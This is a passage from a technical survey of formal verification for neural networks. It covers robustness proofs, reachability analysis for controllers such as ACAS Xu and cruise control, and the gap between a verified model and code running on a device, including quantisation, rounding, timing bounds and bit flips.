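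How large a disturbance the networks could tolerate depended on its type. Marabou found that noise of 0.5% of the signal's amplitude could change the classification of one recording of fault C from urgency 1 to urgency 2. Uniformly distributed noise caused fewer failures than Gaussian or Poisson noise of similar power. Under strong Poisson noise, a fault might go undetected in up to 100% of recordings. Scaling the whole signal by more than 2% often changed the answer, but mostly the urgency. Fault detection itself was quite robust to scaling. Removing up to half of the measurements made little difference for most classes.

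Because a histogram condenses a long signal into a short list of numbers, the team could also prove properties over whole regions of inputs. Marabou proved that the network assigns the highest urgency of fault C to every histogram that meets two conditions the team found. Each bin must lie within the limits seen in the recordings of that class, and the sum of each bin's value multiplied by its position must lie between 2.56 and 4.29.

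| Answer of the fault C network | Conditions that guarantee it | Recordings that the conditions leave out |
|---|---|---|
| No fault C | Bin limits, weighted sum, and limits on moving averages | 1.3% |
| Urgency 1 | Bin limits and weighted sum | 11% |
| Urgency 2 | None found | |
| Urgency 3 | Bin limits and weighted sum | None |

The team found no such conditions for fault D. When such conditions exist, they are more useful than the percentage of recordings for which a proof succeeded, because the satellite's software could check each new histogram against them to determine immediately whether the guarantee applies. However, the guarantee covers only the network's output, and a histogram that meets the conditions could still come from a wheel with a different fault.

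### Rotation, scaling and camera movement

A camera movement, like a change in brightness, alters all the pixels together, but the MetaRoom benchmark treats them as independent. It uses a detailed three-dimensional model of indoor scenes to compute the lowest and highest value that each pixel reaches as the camera moves, and the verifier lets every pixel vary separately between those two values. This is probably why the camera movements in the benchmark are so small. A query that covers 0.00025° in either direction spans 0.0005°, so covering one degree for a single image would take 2,000 queries.

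The alternative is to keep the angle as the input by adding layers in front of the network, or to train a second network to draw the changed image. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a generative network slants a handwritten digit and a classifier has to recognise the result. In a benchmark from Stony Brook University, a generative network draws the view from a car behind another vehicle. Its five inputs are the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings.

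With so few inputs, an engineer could in principle verify a component over a whole range of scenes instead of variations on single recordings. Cofer similarly asked whether engineers could judge training data in "scenario space" instead of "pixel space". Verifying generated scenes has the same weakness as using the blur network, because a proof covers only the scenes that the generative network can produce, and someone has to show that these resemble what the camera will record.

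Safe Intelligence has its own method, H²V, for rotation, scaling and translation. The company reported validating classifiers of up to 300 million parameters, which according to AI Engineer include vision transformers. The largest classifier is about 4,000 times the size of the transformers in VNN-COMP 2026, where α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the problems unsolved.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of variation. In the competition, all 3,072 input values can change independently, while a rotation combined with scaling and a shift in two directions has only four parameters. AI Engineer describes H²V as combining "space-filling dimensionality reduction" and "Hölder optimisation". Methods of this type run the network at selected points and calculate how much its output could change between them, so the size of the network mainly affects how long each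 run takes.

The principle is easiest to see with rotation alone. Let $m(\theta)$ be the margin by which the correct class leads the others when the image is rotated by $\theta$. The answer stays correct as long as $m$ is positive. Suppose that $m$ changes by at most $L$ per degree, and that an engineer has measured it at two angles $h$ degrees apart, with results $m_1$ and $m_2$. Everywhere between those angles,

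$$m(\theta)\ge\frac{m_1+m_2-Lh}{2}.$$

If the margin $m$ is 3 at 10° and 2 at 11°, and $L$ is 4, then $m$ is at least 0.5 between those angles and the answer can't change. If the true value of $L$ is 6, the formula gives −0.5 and the proof fails.

For several parameters, a space-filling curve winds through the whole range of combinations, so that one number $s$ gives the position along it. The search then has one dimension, but the limit on change gets weaker. For $d$ parameters it takes the form

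$$|m(s)-m(s')|\le H\,|s-s'|^{1/d},$$

which mathematicians call a Hölder condition. With four parameters, the points have to be 16 times closer together to halve the possible change between them.

A guarantee of this kind is sound only if the constant used, $L$ or $H$, is at least as large as the true one. AI Engineer reports that the soundness of H²V depends on specified conditions but doesn't name them. For any method based on a Hölder condition, a large enough constant must be one of them. Engineers can calculate a safe value from the network's weights, but for a large network it is usually so high that the points would have to be impractically close together. They can also estimate the constant from the points they have measured. This gives a much lower value but can miss a narrow range in which the margin falls steeply, so the result is a thorough test rather than a proof.

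When the software rotates an image by blending neighbouring pixels, the margin changes continuously with the angle. Copying the nearest pixel instead makes the margin jump at certain angles, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

The figure of 300 million parameters is therefore plausible, but it describes the size of network the method can handle, and each result still covers only variations on one image. The claim comes from Safe Intelligence, and no independent comparison has tested it. A client should ask how the company obtains the constant for the client's own network, and whether the report will distinguish results based on a calculated value from those based on an estimate.

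### Object detectors

An object detector is harder to specify than a classifier because it returns many bounding boxes and can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or give an object the wrong label or location.

The property for the small YOLO detector in VNN-COMP mainly addresses the first of these. For any permitted change to the image, at least one box must identify the original object with a confidence above a set threshold. The property allows any box to do this because a slight change in the image can make a neighbouring box take over from the one that originally found the object. Requiring the original box to stay correct would count this harmless change as a failure. Neither version rules out extra boxes around objects that don't exist, which could make a vehicle brake unnecessarily.

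Position needs a separate property, and developers usually measure its accuracy by *intersection over union*, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This involves multiplying and dividing the outputs, which many verifiers can't handle. Engineers can instead limit how far each edge moves and calculate the lowest possible intersection over union by hand. If a box measures 20 by 20 pixels and no edge moves by more than one pixel, the worst case is a box that shrinks to 18 by 18, which gives $324/400$, or 81%. Many detectors compute positions and sizes from their raw outputs with increasing functions, so engineers can convert a limit on an edge into limits on the raw outputs, as the Boeing study did with its sigmoid.

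Most detectors also finish with ordinary code that removes duplicates by deleting a box when a more confident one overlaps it. A correct box in the raw output can disappear if the network places a wrong but more confident box on top of it. To rule this out, the property has to require that, for every permitted change to the image, no overlapping box with a different class gets a higher confidence.

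## Controllers that act in a feedback loop

A controller's output changes its next input, as ACAS Xu advisories do. The safety requirement therefore applies to the whole system's path over time. For example, the gap between two cars must never fall below a set distance. A proof about the network alone covers only one decision at a time.

### Sound decisions and a collision

Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, trained three small networks to imitate a conventional adaptive cruise control. Each network takes the car's own speed, the relative speed of the car in front and the distance to it, and returns an acceleration. Their verifier, NeVer2, checked three properties in under a minute each. It proved that the acceleration stays between −3 and 1 m/s² for all three networks. All three failed the other two properties, which forbid speeding up when the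 car in front is too near and braking when it is far away. With a tolerance of 20 metres, one network passed the first of these two properties and another passed the second.

A network that satisfied all three properties could still cause a crash. The "too near" property allows zero acceleration, so a car that holds its speed towards a stationary lorry satisfies it until impact.

The failures are also hard to interpret because the study's printed formulas don match its definition of safe distance. The study defines safe distance as the car's own speed multiplied by a headway time, plus a margin. With a headway of 1.5 seconds and a margin of 5 metres, this gives 50 metres at 30 m/s. But the printed formulas use the relative speed, which is zero when both cars drive equally fast. The safe distance is then only 5 metres, so a gap of 6 metres counts as far and the network must not brake. If NeVer2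 checked the formulas as printed, a network that correctly braked at that gap would fail.

### Following a set of states through time

*Reachability analysis* follows every possible path at once. It repeats four steps:

1. Take a set that contains every state the system could be in now.
2. Bound the network's output over that set, using methods such as bound propagation.
3. Use the physical model, usually a set of differential equations, to compute a new set that contains every state the system could reach by the next decision.
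4. Check that no state on the way is unsafe, then start again from the new set.

If the sets contain no unsafe states up to the chosen time limit, the system is safe for that long. If they do contain an unsafe state, the result is usually undecided, because the sets may include states that the system never reaches.

Suppose the state $x$ starts between 0.9 and 1.1, the controller is $N(x)=-x$, and the next state is $x+0.5\,N(x)$. Bounding the control separately from the state puts $N(x)$ between −1.1 and −0.9, so the next state lies between $0.9-0.55=0.35$ and $1.1-0.45=0.65$. This range is too wide because its lower limit combines the smallest state with the control for the largest. Keeping the control's dependence on the state gives $x-0.5x=0.5x$, which lies between 0.45 and 0.55.

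The first range is three times as wide as the second. The overestimate grows with every step because computing the bounds separately multiplies the width by 1.5 each time, while the true width halves.

| Step | True range | Range from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.225 to 0.275 | 0.025 to 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.1125 to 0.1375 | −0.2125 to 0.4625 |
| 10 | 0.0009 to 0.0011 | −5.77 to 5.77 |

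If $x$ were a distance and a negative value meant a collision, the analysis would raise a false alarm at the third step.

Engineers can split the starting set, but the range for each piece still grows by half at every step. Keeping each piece within its original target width of 0.2 after ten steps would take 58 pieces, or about 11 million for a system with four such variables. Expressing the control as a function of the state, with a small error term, is usually better because it preserves the control's dependence on the state.

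Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) describe two further remedies in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. One is to treat several steps as a single optimisation problem, which is more precise but takes more computing. The other is to work backwards from the unsafe states and find every state that could lead to one within the last few steps. The forward analysis can then stop early, provided its final set contains none of those states. For a 20-step problem, they run 15 steps forwards and 5 backwards. Backward steps take more computing, so they never make up more than a quarter of the total.

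### Twelve days of computing for ACAS Xu

Researchers at Collins Aerospace, the engineering school ISAE-SUPAERO and the research institute ONERA applied reachability analysis to ACAS Xu. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* explains that earlier methods assumed the controller was a single network. But ACAS Xu switches between networks according to the previous advisory and surrounds them with ordinary code. The researchers therefore paired each box of aircraft states with one advisory and analysed the code along with the networks.

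The controller makes a decision every second. For each second, the method computes boxes that contain every position the aircraft could pass through. Checking positions only at whole seconds would be unsafe, because two aircraft closing at 1,300 feet per second could cross a 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. The method then bounds the network's scores and continues the analysis separately for each advisory that could have the best score.

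With five advisories, the number of boxes could grow to about $10^{14}$ in 20 seconds. The method keeps at most five by repeatedly merging the two closest boxes that share an advisory. The merged box contains both originals, so the result remains sound, but it also contains states that were in neither.

In the test case, both aircraft fly at the same altitude, the controlled aircraft at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. An encounter starts when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet and ends when it leaves that range. The system fails if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other. The researchers divided the starting positions and headings into 198,764 cells and split those that failed verification, up to twice. After about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores, they had proved that 90.3% of the starting states were safe.

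The other 9.7% are undecided, since the method does not search for actual collisions. Coverage was lowest, at around 75%, for intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right. Some of these cases may have failed only because the encounter lasts longer than the 20 seconds the algorithm allows. For example, an intruder that appears 45° to the left of the nose and flies 60° to the right of one's own course takes about 24 seconds to cross the circle if neither aircraft turns.

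The researchers suggest that the aircraft could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter starts in an undecided cell. However, the map of proved cells applies to a single pair of speeds. Covering a range of speeds would add two dimensions to a problem that already took 12 days.

### What the tools could do in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for closed-loop verification tools. In 2026, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). Between them, the tools settled nine benchmarks as specified and one in a simplified form. They solved the other two only for smaller sets of starting states.

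| Benchmark | Time covered | Hidden layers | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 5 of 20 neurons | Proved by all four tools | 0.1–3 s |
| Simplified car reaching a target | 10 s | 1 of 500 | Proved by three | 7–11 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | 2 of 64 | Proved by two | 135 s and 412 s |
| Same robot, robust training | 6 s | 2 of 64 | Proved by all four | 2–33 s |
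| Quadrotor holding its altitude | 5 s | 3 of 64 | Proved by two | 33 s and 3,466 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 10 s | Not stated | Proved by CORA for a reduced set | 227 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 2 of 256 | Proved by JuliaReach for a reduced set | 7 s |

None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, so they are tiny compared with VGG-16 and other networks that verifiers can analyse in isolation. The problems also cover short periods, a second or less in two of the pendulum problems. The tools decided essentially the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

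The cart-pole system is hard to verify because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so covering ten seconds of operation requires 500 rounds of analysis. CORA succeeded only after reducing the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume of starting states.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to its speed limit, which is a nonlinear function of the distance between the two spacecraft. The starting set probably also contributes. At the closest starting position, the highest permitted starting speed is already 98% of the limit, so slightly loose bounds are enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach proved the property with the range of starting velocities halved.

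As with image classifiers, training strongly affects verification time. The robot benchmark includes two networks of the same size. CORA needed 412 seconds for the one trained in the ordinary way, on single points, but 2 seconds for the one its developers trained on whole sets of inputs.

### Staying inside a safe envelope

A time limit of 5 or 40 seconds is too short for a cruise control that may run for hours. A proof about a single step can sometimes cover unlimited time. In the small example above, every state between −1.1 and 1.1 moves to a state between −0.55 and 0.55, which is inside the original range. The same argument applies to every later step, so a state that starts in the range never leaves it. A set with this property is called an *invariant*.

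*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer) shows how to turn a requirement on the whole system into a property of the network alone. The method uses a *control envelope*, a rule that specifies which actions are safe in each state. Engineers first need a proof, either published or made with a theorem prover, that any controller that obeys the envelope keeps the system within an invariant, a set of states that contains no unsafe state. A verifier must then show that the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the invariant, which does not require simulating the system's motion.

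Take a car closing on another at speed $v$ with a gap $p$. It can brake at 5 m/s² and makes one decision per second. It can still avoid a collision if $v^2/10<p$, which defines the invariant. An acceleration $a$ is safe if the car still satisfies this condition one second later:

$$\frac{(v+a)^2}{10}<p-v-\frac{a}{2}.$$

At $v=20$ and $p=50$, the car is still safe because it needs 40 metres to match the other car's speed and has 50. If it holds its speed for a second, the gap shrinks to 30 metres, which is too short, so the envelope excludes $a=0$. This rules out the behaviour of the car in the earlier example, which satisfied the "too near" property until it hit the lorry. Full braking is safe because after one second the car needs 22.5 metres and has 32.5.

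Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they cannot handle the squares in this formula directly. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that bounds each nonlinear condition with linear pieces and passes the resulting linear problems to an ordinary verifier. Some of the counterexamples the verifier returns result only from the approximation, so the tool rechecks every counterexample against the exact formula, within a region where the ReLU network is linear, and discards the false ones.

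The cruise control networks took between 47 and 300 seconds to analyse. The analysis also covered eight networks from a vertical collision avoidance system, each with 270 ReLUs, for an intruder in level flight. It considered height differences of up to 8,000 feet, whereas the ARCH benchmark on a similar system starts from a band only 4 feet high. Two networks were proved safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and listing every region of counterexamples took roughly four to five and a half hours per network. In one counterexample, a network switched its advice from climbing to descending, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

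These proofs leave out "clear of conflict" advisories, and even the two safe networks had counterexamples when the intruder could climb or descend. An envelope can also be stricter than necessary, so a network that leaves it is not always dangerous. The main difficulty is that someone must first find an envelope and prove it safe. Experts have done this for cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance, but a manufacturer with an unusual machine may have no earlier work to build on.

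### Choosing a method for CERN's machines

These methods might also apply to control problems at CERN besides its cooling tower. Fink and colleagues describe a network that would help align crystal collimators in the Large Hadron Collider, and reinforcement learning for steering particle beams.

Some questions about these networks involve no feedback. For example, engineers wanted to know whether the cooling tower network could ever command a fan speed in a given range. An ordinary verifier can try to prove that it never does, and any counterexample is an input that produces such a speed. Whether the temperature stays within limits over time, however, depends on the feedback loop.

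Fink and colleagues compare three approaches to verifying feedback loops. Reachability analysis handles networks of moderate size but usually covers only a fixed number of steps. Lyapunov and barrier functions can cover unlimited time. A *Lyapunov function* is a quantity that keeps falling as the system approaches its target, such as $|x|$ in the small example, which halves at every step. A *barrier function* separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. Both kinds of function suit continuous tasks such as temperature regulation, but finding a valid one for a large network remains a research problem.

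The third approach is model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach. It can express complex requirements and can analyse the code that runs on the final controller, so it may find errors introduced when the network was converted. However, it scales worst of the three, and CERN's experience confirmed that it does not suit large networks.

A cooling tower runs for months, so a proof that covers a few minutes has limited value unless it also establishes an invariant. Reachability analysis is more useful for a manoeuvre that ends, such as a docking or an encounter between two aircraft.

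### The model of the physical system

These proofs all assume that the equations for the physical system are right. The ACAS Xu analysis assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed and that the aircraft starts turning at the full commanded rate instantly. The proof therefore doesn't cover an intruder that turns towards the aircraft, even in the 90.3% of starting states that passed.

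Two proofs about cruise control can cover different dangers. The envelope proof by Teuber and colleagues holds for a trip of any length, but only if the car in front never changes speed. In the ARCH benchmark, the car in front slows down suddenly, but the proof covers only five seconds. Neither proof covers a long trip in ordinary traffic, where the car in front changes speed.

A controller's timing can change the verification result. Three ARCH tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can analyse only controllers that update continuously, and under that assumption it found that the same network violates the requirement. A delay in the product's software could matter just as much, so the model has to use the timing of the real device.

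Engineers can allow for some errors by adding a bounded disturbance to the equations, as the simplified car benchmark does for acceleration, or by giving the network a slightly wrong state to represent sensor error. Both methods make the sets larger and the proof harder. Engineers can also record the real system in operation and compare its path with the computed sets. A path that leaves the sets shows that the model or the assumed range of disturbances is wrong, but one that stays inside supports the model only under the recorded conditions.

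## From the proved model to the code on the device

A verifier usually analyses an ONNX file using exact real arithmetic, while the product runs machine code that rounds. Several programs transform the network between the ONNX file and the machine code, and each can change the function the network computes. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the proved property still holds for the code on the device.

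Avionics makers must normally check requirements on the target computer, unless they can justify relying on results from another environment. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) propose such a justification for neural networks in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* and try it on two helicopter components.

### From training file to processor

*Export* writes the trained network to an ONNX file. The exporter determines which ONNX operations the file uses and may drop details of how the training software computed them. Valot and colleagues had to adapt the exported files before generating code, because the code generators did not support some of the operations or settings. Roy and colleagues recommend recording the ONNX version with every verification task, since the VNN-LIB file does not include it and a later version may change an operation. Running ONNX's validity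 checker separately is also worthwhile because, according to ONNX's security documentation, loading a file does not run it.

*Optimisation* rewrites the network to run faster, for example by merging neighbouring layers. Even a correct rewrite can change how results are rounded, and optimisers have bugs. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports 29 previously unknown bugs in TVM, a compiler for neural networks, and 13 in ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files. Of these, 22 in TVM and 8 in ONNX Runtime were in optimisation. A bug that slightly alters an output is harder to notice than one that crashes the compiler. It is therefore safer to verify the network after optimising it than before.

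*Quantisation* replaces 32-bit floating-point numbers with small integers, often 8-bit, to save memory. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common scheme that divides each weight by a fixed step and rounds to the nearest integer. With 4 bits and a largest weight of 1, the step is 1/7. A weight of 0.8 then becomes 6, which stands for about 0.857.

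*Code generation* turns the network into source code, usually in C, and fixes the order of the additions. The order matters because a computer rounds after each one. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, although the true answer is 1. Generators also don't support every type of layer. None of the ones Valot and colleagues considered supported the recurrent layers in one of their networks, so they rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software.

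The compiler can change the rounding again by merging a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice, or by keeping an intermediate result at higher precision. Valot and colleagues switched compiler optimisation off, which avoids many of these changes but makes the code slower.

During *execution*, a graphics card or a multi-core processor may add numbers in an order that varies between runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit differences of this kind. One classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.1% in 32-bit arithmetic. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but the example shows that a proof in real numbers does not always hold on the device.

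### The margin argument

Suppose the verifier has proved that the model's output never exceeds $b$, and the requirement sets a limit of $c$, leaving a margin of $m=c-b$. If the device's output differs from the model's by at most $d$ for every permitted input, it cannot exceed $b+d$, so the requirement still holds on the device when $d\le m$.

For the small network $y=h_1+h_2$, branch and bound proved $y\le 2$ against a limit of 2.5, so the margin is 0.5. If the device stores $h_1$ and $h_2$ in 4 bits each, each value has 16 levels between 0 and 2, spaced 0.133 apart. Rounding to the nearest level then changes each value by at most 0.067. Together the two errors change $y$ by at most 0.133, so the device's output stays below 2.14.

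This argument requires knowing the actual bound the verifier computed. If the verifier returns only "proved" for $y\le 2.5$, the margin could be zero. The engineers can then run the verifier on a stricter property, here $y\le 2.36$, which leaves enough room for the rounding error.

The example is easier than a real component because all its weights are 1 or −1, which the 4-bit scheme stores exactly, and because it assumes exact inputs. Rounding the inputs to 4 bits would change $y$ by up to another 0.133, which still fits within the margin.

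Depth is a bigger problem, because each layer passes on the errors of the one before. If $e_k$ is the largest error after layer $k$, then

$$e_k\le A_k\,e_{k-1}+r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the new rounding error and $A_k$ is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any neuron in the layer. ReLU never enlarges an error. With $A_k=3$ and $r_k=0.067$ in every layer, the bound grows from 0.067 after the first layer to about 8 after the fifth, which would exceed almost any margin. The real error is usually much smaller because many of the rounding errors cancel, but this formula can't take advantage of that.

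Some properties need a larger margin or have none at all. In a classifier, the winning score can fall by $d$ while another rises by $d$, so the lead must exceed $2d$. Monotonicity has no fixed margin, because it must hold even between inputs that are almost equal. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function $x/(1+|x|)$, which always increases in real arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives a smaller output, 0.93749994. A manufacturer that has proved monotonicity for the model can therefore claim it for the device only to within a tolerance of $2d$.

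### Measuring or bounding the difference

Valot and colleagues measured $d$ on test data. Their two components estimate an aircraft's weight and its loads. They started from accuracy requirements instead of proved properties, but the reasoning is the same. For each requirement, they calculated how much the device could differ from the trained model before the component might fail it. The strictest requirement for the weight estimator allowed a difference of 0.008.

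| Arithmetic | Processor | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Embedded PowerPC | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | Server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | Server | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | Server | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point, shortened from 32 bits | Server | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers | Server | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | Server | 0.03 | No |

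The limit of 0.008 may be too high. It comes from a requirement on $R^2$, a measure of how much of the variation in the true answers the model explains. Valot and colleagues' formula uses the model's average signed error, which is 0.017. In the worst case, the device's deviations are always in the same direction as the model's errors, and the formula should use the average absolute error of 0.053 instead. This gives a limit of about 0.003, which makes ordinary 16-bit floating point borderline. The 32-bit code, the only version that ran on the embedded processor, easily meets either limit.

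A more basic weakness is that 4,288 test samples do not cover every input. If the samples were chosen at random and none exceeds a threshold, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.07% of similar inputs exceed it. Valot and colleagues suggest that future work could prove the bound instead.

For floating-point code, engineers can calculate a bound. If a neuron adds $n$ products in 32-bit arithmetic, in whatever order, the rounding error is at most about

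$$n\cdot 2^{-24}\,\big(|w_1x_1|+\dots+|w_nx_n|\big).$$

For 400 inputs, the factor in front of the bracket is about 0.00002. The formula for $e_k$ then propagates the error through the layers. The bound holds for any order of addition that the code generator, compiler and processor produce. Checking it would also have revealed the problem with the networks built by Szász and colleagues, which rely on weights of about 16 million or more. With weights that large, the bound exceeds 1, which is larger than any reasonable margin.

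A tighter method is to give the verifier each rounding error as an extra input. For the small network, this means analysing $y=h_1+h_2+e_1+e_2$, with $e_1$ and $e_2$ between −0.067 and 0.067. The verifier can then compute how the errors combine in later layers instead of assuming the worst case at each layer. The extra inputs make the proof take longer.

### Verifying the quantised network

The word "quantised" can refer to two designs. In the one Zhang and colleagues use, the device stores the weights as integers but converts them back to floating-point numbers before calculating. Engineers can put the converted weights in an ONNX file and run an ordinary verifier on it. The proof then covers the rounded weights exactly, and $d$ only has to account for floating-point rounding.

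In the other design, the device calculates with integers as well. This removes the problem of order, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no sum overflows. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) recommends quantised networks as one way to avoid floating-point errors. Overflow is easy to rule out with enough bits. A 32-bit register can hold the sum of over 130,000 products of 8-bit numbers, but a 16-bit register can overflow when the third product is added.

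Rounding between layers replaces each linear piece of the network's function with a series of steps, which makes it harder to verify. An exact encoding as a mixed-integer program needs an integer variable for every rounded value, even in neurons whose ReLU an ordinary verifier would not have to split into cases. Exact verification is therefore worth trying mainly when the margin is too small to rely on a bound on the difference between the model's and the device's outputs. If the component has only a few inputs, engineers can instead round them to a grid and run every grid point on the device.

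### Verifying the C code

Verifying the generated C program directly would be simpler than making these arguments. Software verifiers already handle floating-point arithmetic, including the rounding and order of operations in the code itself. Manino and colleagues tested how well this works.

One benchmark contains 912 small C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program includes a property whose truth was established independently wherever possible, either by running every possible 32-bit input, for functions of one variable, or by constructing the problem so that the answer was known. The property holds in 450 programs and fails in 462, so a tool that always gave the same answer would be wrong about half the time. Eight verifiers from the 2024 edition of an annual software verification competition were run with their developers'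 settings and limited to 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools were right on 11% of the programs and wrong on 3%. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time. PeSCo's ten wrong answers were false proofs, which are much more dangerous. It reported 34 proofs in total.

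Size was the main obstacle. On average, the tools solved 42% of the problems about a single layer with two to ten values. They solved 3% of the 296 problems about small controllers and none of the 35 about another group of networks, although these networks have at most three hidden layers of up to 256 neurons. Both of these problem sets came from VNN-COMP, where ordinary verifiers had already solved them in real arithmetic.

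Missing definitions also caused errors, because many programs call functions, such as the exponential, whose source code the tools did not have. When Manino and colleagues added source code from a standard mathematical library, nearly all the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka on those programs disappeared. The tools have not improved steadily since. A 2026 revision of the study reports that the 2025 version of ESBMC, which the same researchers help to develop, gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, while the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and none wrong.

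The study also checked whether counterexamples still cause violations after the network is translated to C. For 2 of 208 violated properties from VNN-COMP, none of the recorded counterexamples did. An engineer should therefore run every counterexample on the device before changing the network because of it.

For now, software verifiers are useful for small pieces of the component, such as an activation function or the code that prepares the inputs. The network as a whole still needs both a proof about the model and a margin.

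### Proved building blocks

Another option is to prove the code for each type of layer once and reuse it in every network. This first requires an exact definition of what each layer computes, which ONNX lacks. The working group for SONNX, a safety-related subset of ONNX, is writing these definitions. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Airbus, Thales, ONERA and CEA among the group's members. DATE's *SONNX* describes a session at the 2026 DATE conference that presented the group's first results.

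In *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a public collection of code from this work, the developers write a mathematical definition and a detailed implementation of each operation in the proof tool Why3. They prove that the implementation matches the definition, then extract C code from the implementation. Manufacturers could use this C code as a reference for testing faster versions.

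The collection covers only a subset of the ONNX operations, and its example network is a logistic regression, one of the simplest models. The proof also does not cover the extraction to C or the compiler. Still, the effort for each operation does not grow with the number of layers in a network, so this approach avoids the obstacle that stopped most of the software verifiers.

### Time and memory

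A proof about an output does not cover when the output arrives. A collision warning that comes two seconds late may be useless, and the proofs about feedback loops assume a fixed time between decisions. Engineers need a separate bound on the *worst-case execution time*, the longest the code can take on the device for any input. Average running times do not provide this bound. Christensen and colleagues, for instance, report averages for their safety nets over 5,000 samples per network on a workstation.

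Most neural networks perform nearly the same operations for every input, which makes their timing easier to analyse than that of most software. The hardware causes most of the difficulty. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes a small race car's controller that had to produce an output every 100 milliseconds, but floating-point arithmetic made the timing analysis too inaccurate to guarantee that it would meet this deadline.

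ACETONE, a code generator from Toulouse, produces C code that suits both certification and timing analysis. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-core version that assigns layers to cores in advance and makes a core wait until its data are ready. The code for each layer stays the same, so moving a layer to another core doesn't change the order of its additions.

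The calculated time bound for an image network was 29.0 billion cycles on one core and 26.8 billion on four, a reduction of only 8%. Two large layers that must run one after the other account for 83% of the total. In the part of the network with parallel branches, the calculated reduction was 46%, but the measured reduction on a four-core chip was 31%. At a billion cycles per second, the four-core bound is about 27 seconds per image, far too long for a function that has to decide every second.

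Those bounds do not apply to the chip that ran the code. The timing tool, OTAWA, doesn't support that chip, so Aït-Aïssa and colleagues calculated the bounds for a different ARM processor. The bounds account for competition between cores over shared memory only through an added margin, though in the measurements this competition severely slowed the input layer. A manufacturer would need a bound for its own chip that includes such delays.

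The network must also fit in the device's memory. The weights of VGG-16 take up 552 MB as 32-bit numbers, more than the 512 MB in the flight management computers mentioned earlier, but only 138 MB as 8-bit integers. The device also needs space for the values passed between layers. ACETONE stores these in fixed-size arrays, so engineers can add up the total before the program runs. They also have to rule out writes past the end of an array, which could overwrite the weights. Program analysers such as Astrée can do this.

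Meeting one of these obligations can make another harder to meet. Smaller integers save memory but use up part of the margin, and compiler optimisation saves time but can change the rounding.

### Bit flips

Memory can change after the software has passed every check. Radiation can flip a stored bit, and so can an attacker using Rowhammer, a technique that repeatedly reads memory rows to disturb the cells next to them. Flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight changes 85 to −43. Floating-point weights can change far more; flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about $1.7\times10^{38}$.

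Even in the small network, one flipped bit can push the output above the proved limit. In 4 bits, the weight −1 is stored as −7. Flipping the sign bit turns this into 1, which represents 0.143, so $h_2$ becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+0.143x_2)$. At the input (1, 1), the output is then 3.14 instead of 2. The network's six weights allow 24 single-bit flips, and four of them can push the output above 2.5.

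Each bit flip produces a different network that needs its own proof. An ACAS Xu network with 13,000 parameters of 8 bits each has 104,000 possible single-bit flips, and verifying them one at a time would be slow. Zhang and colleagues' tool, BFAVerifier, replaces a parameter with the range of values it could take after a flip and bounds the output for the whole range at once. If the bound is too loose, the tool passes an exact version of the problem to a mixed-integer solver. BFAVerifier is sound and complete for the faults it models.

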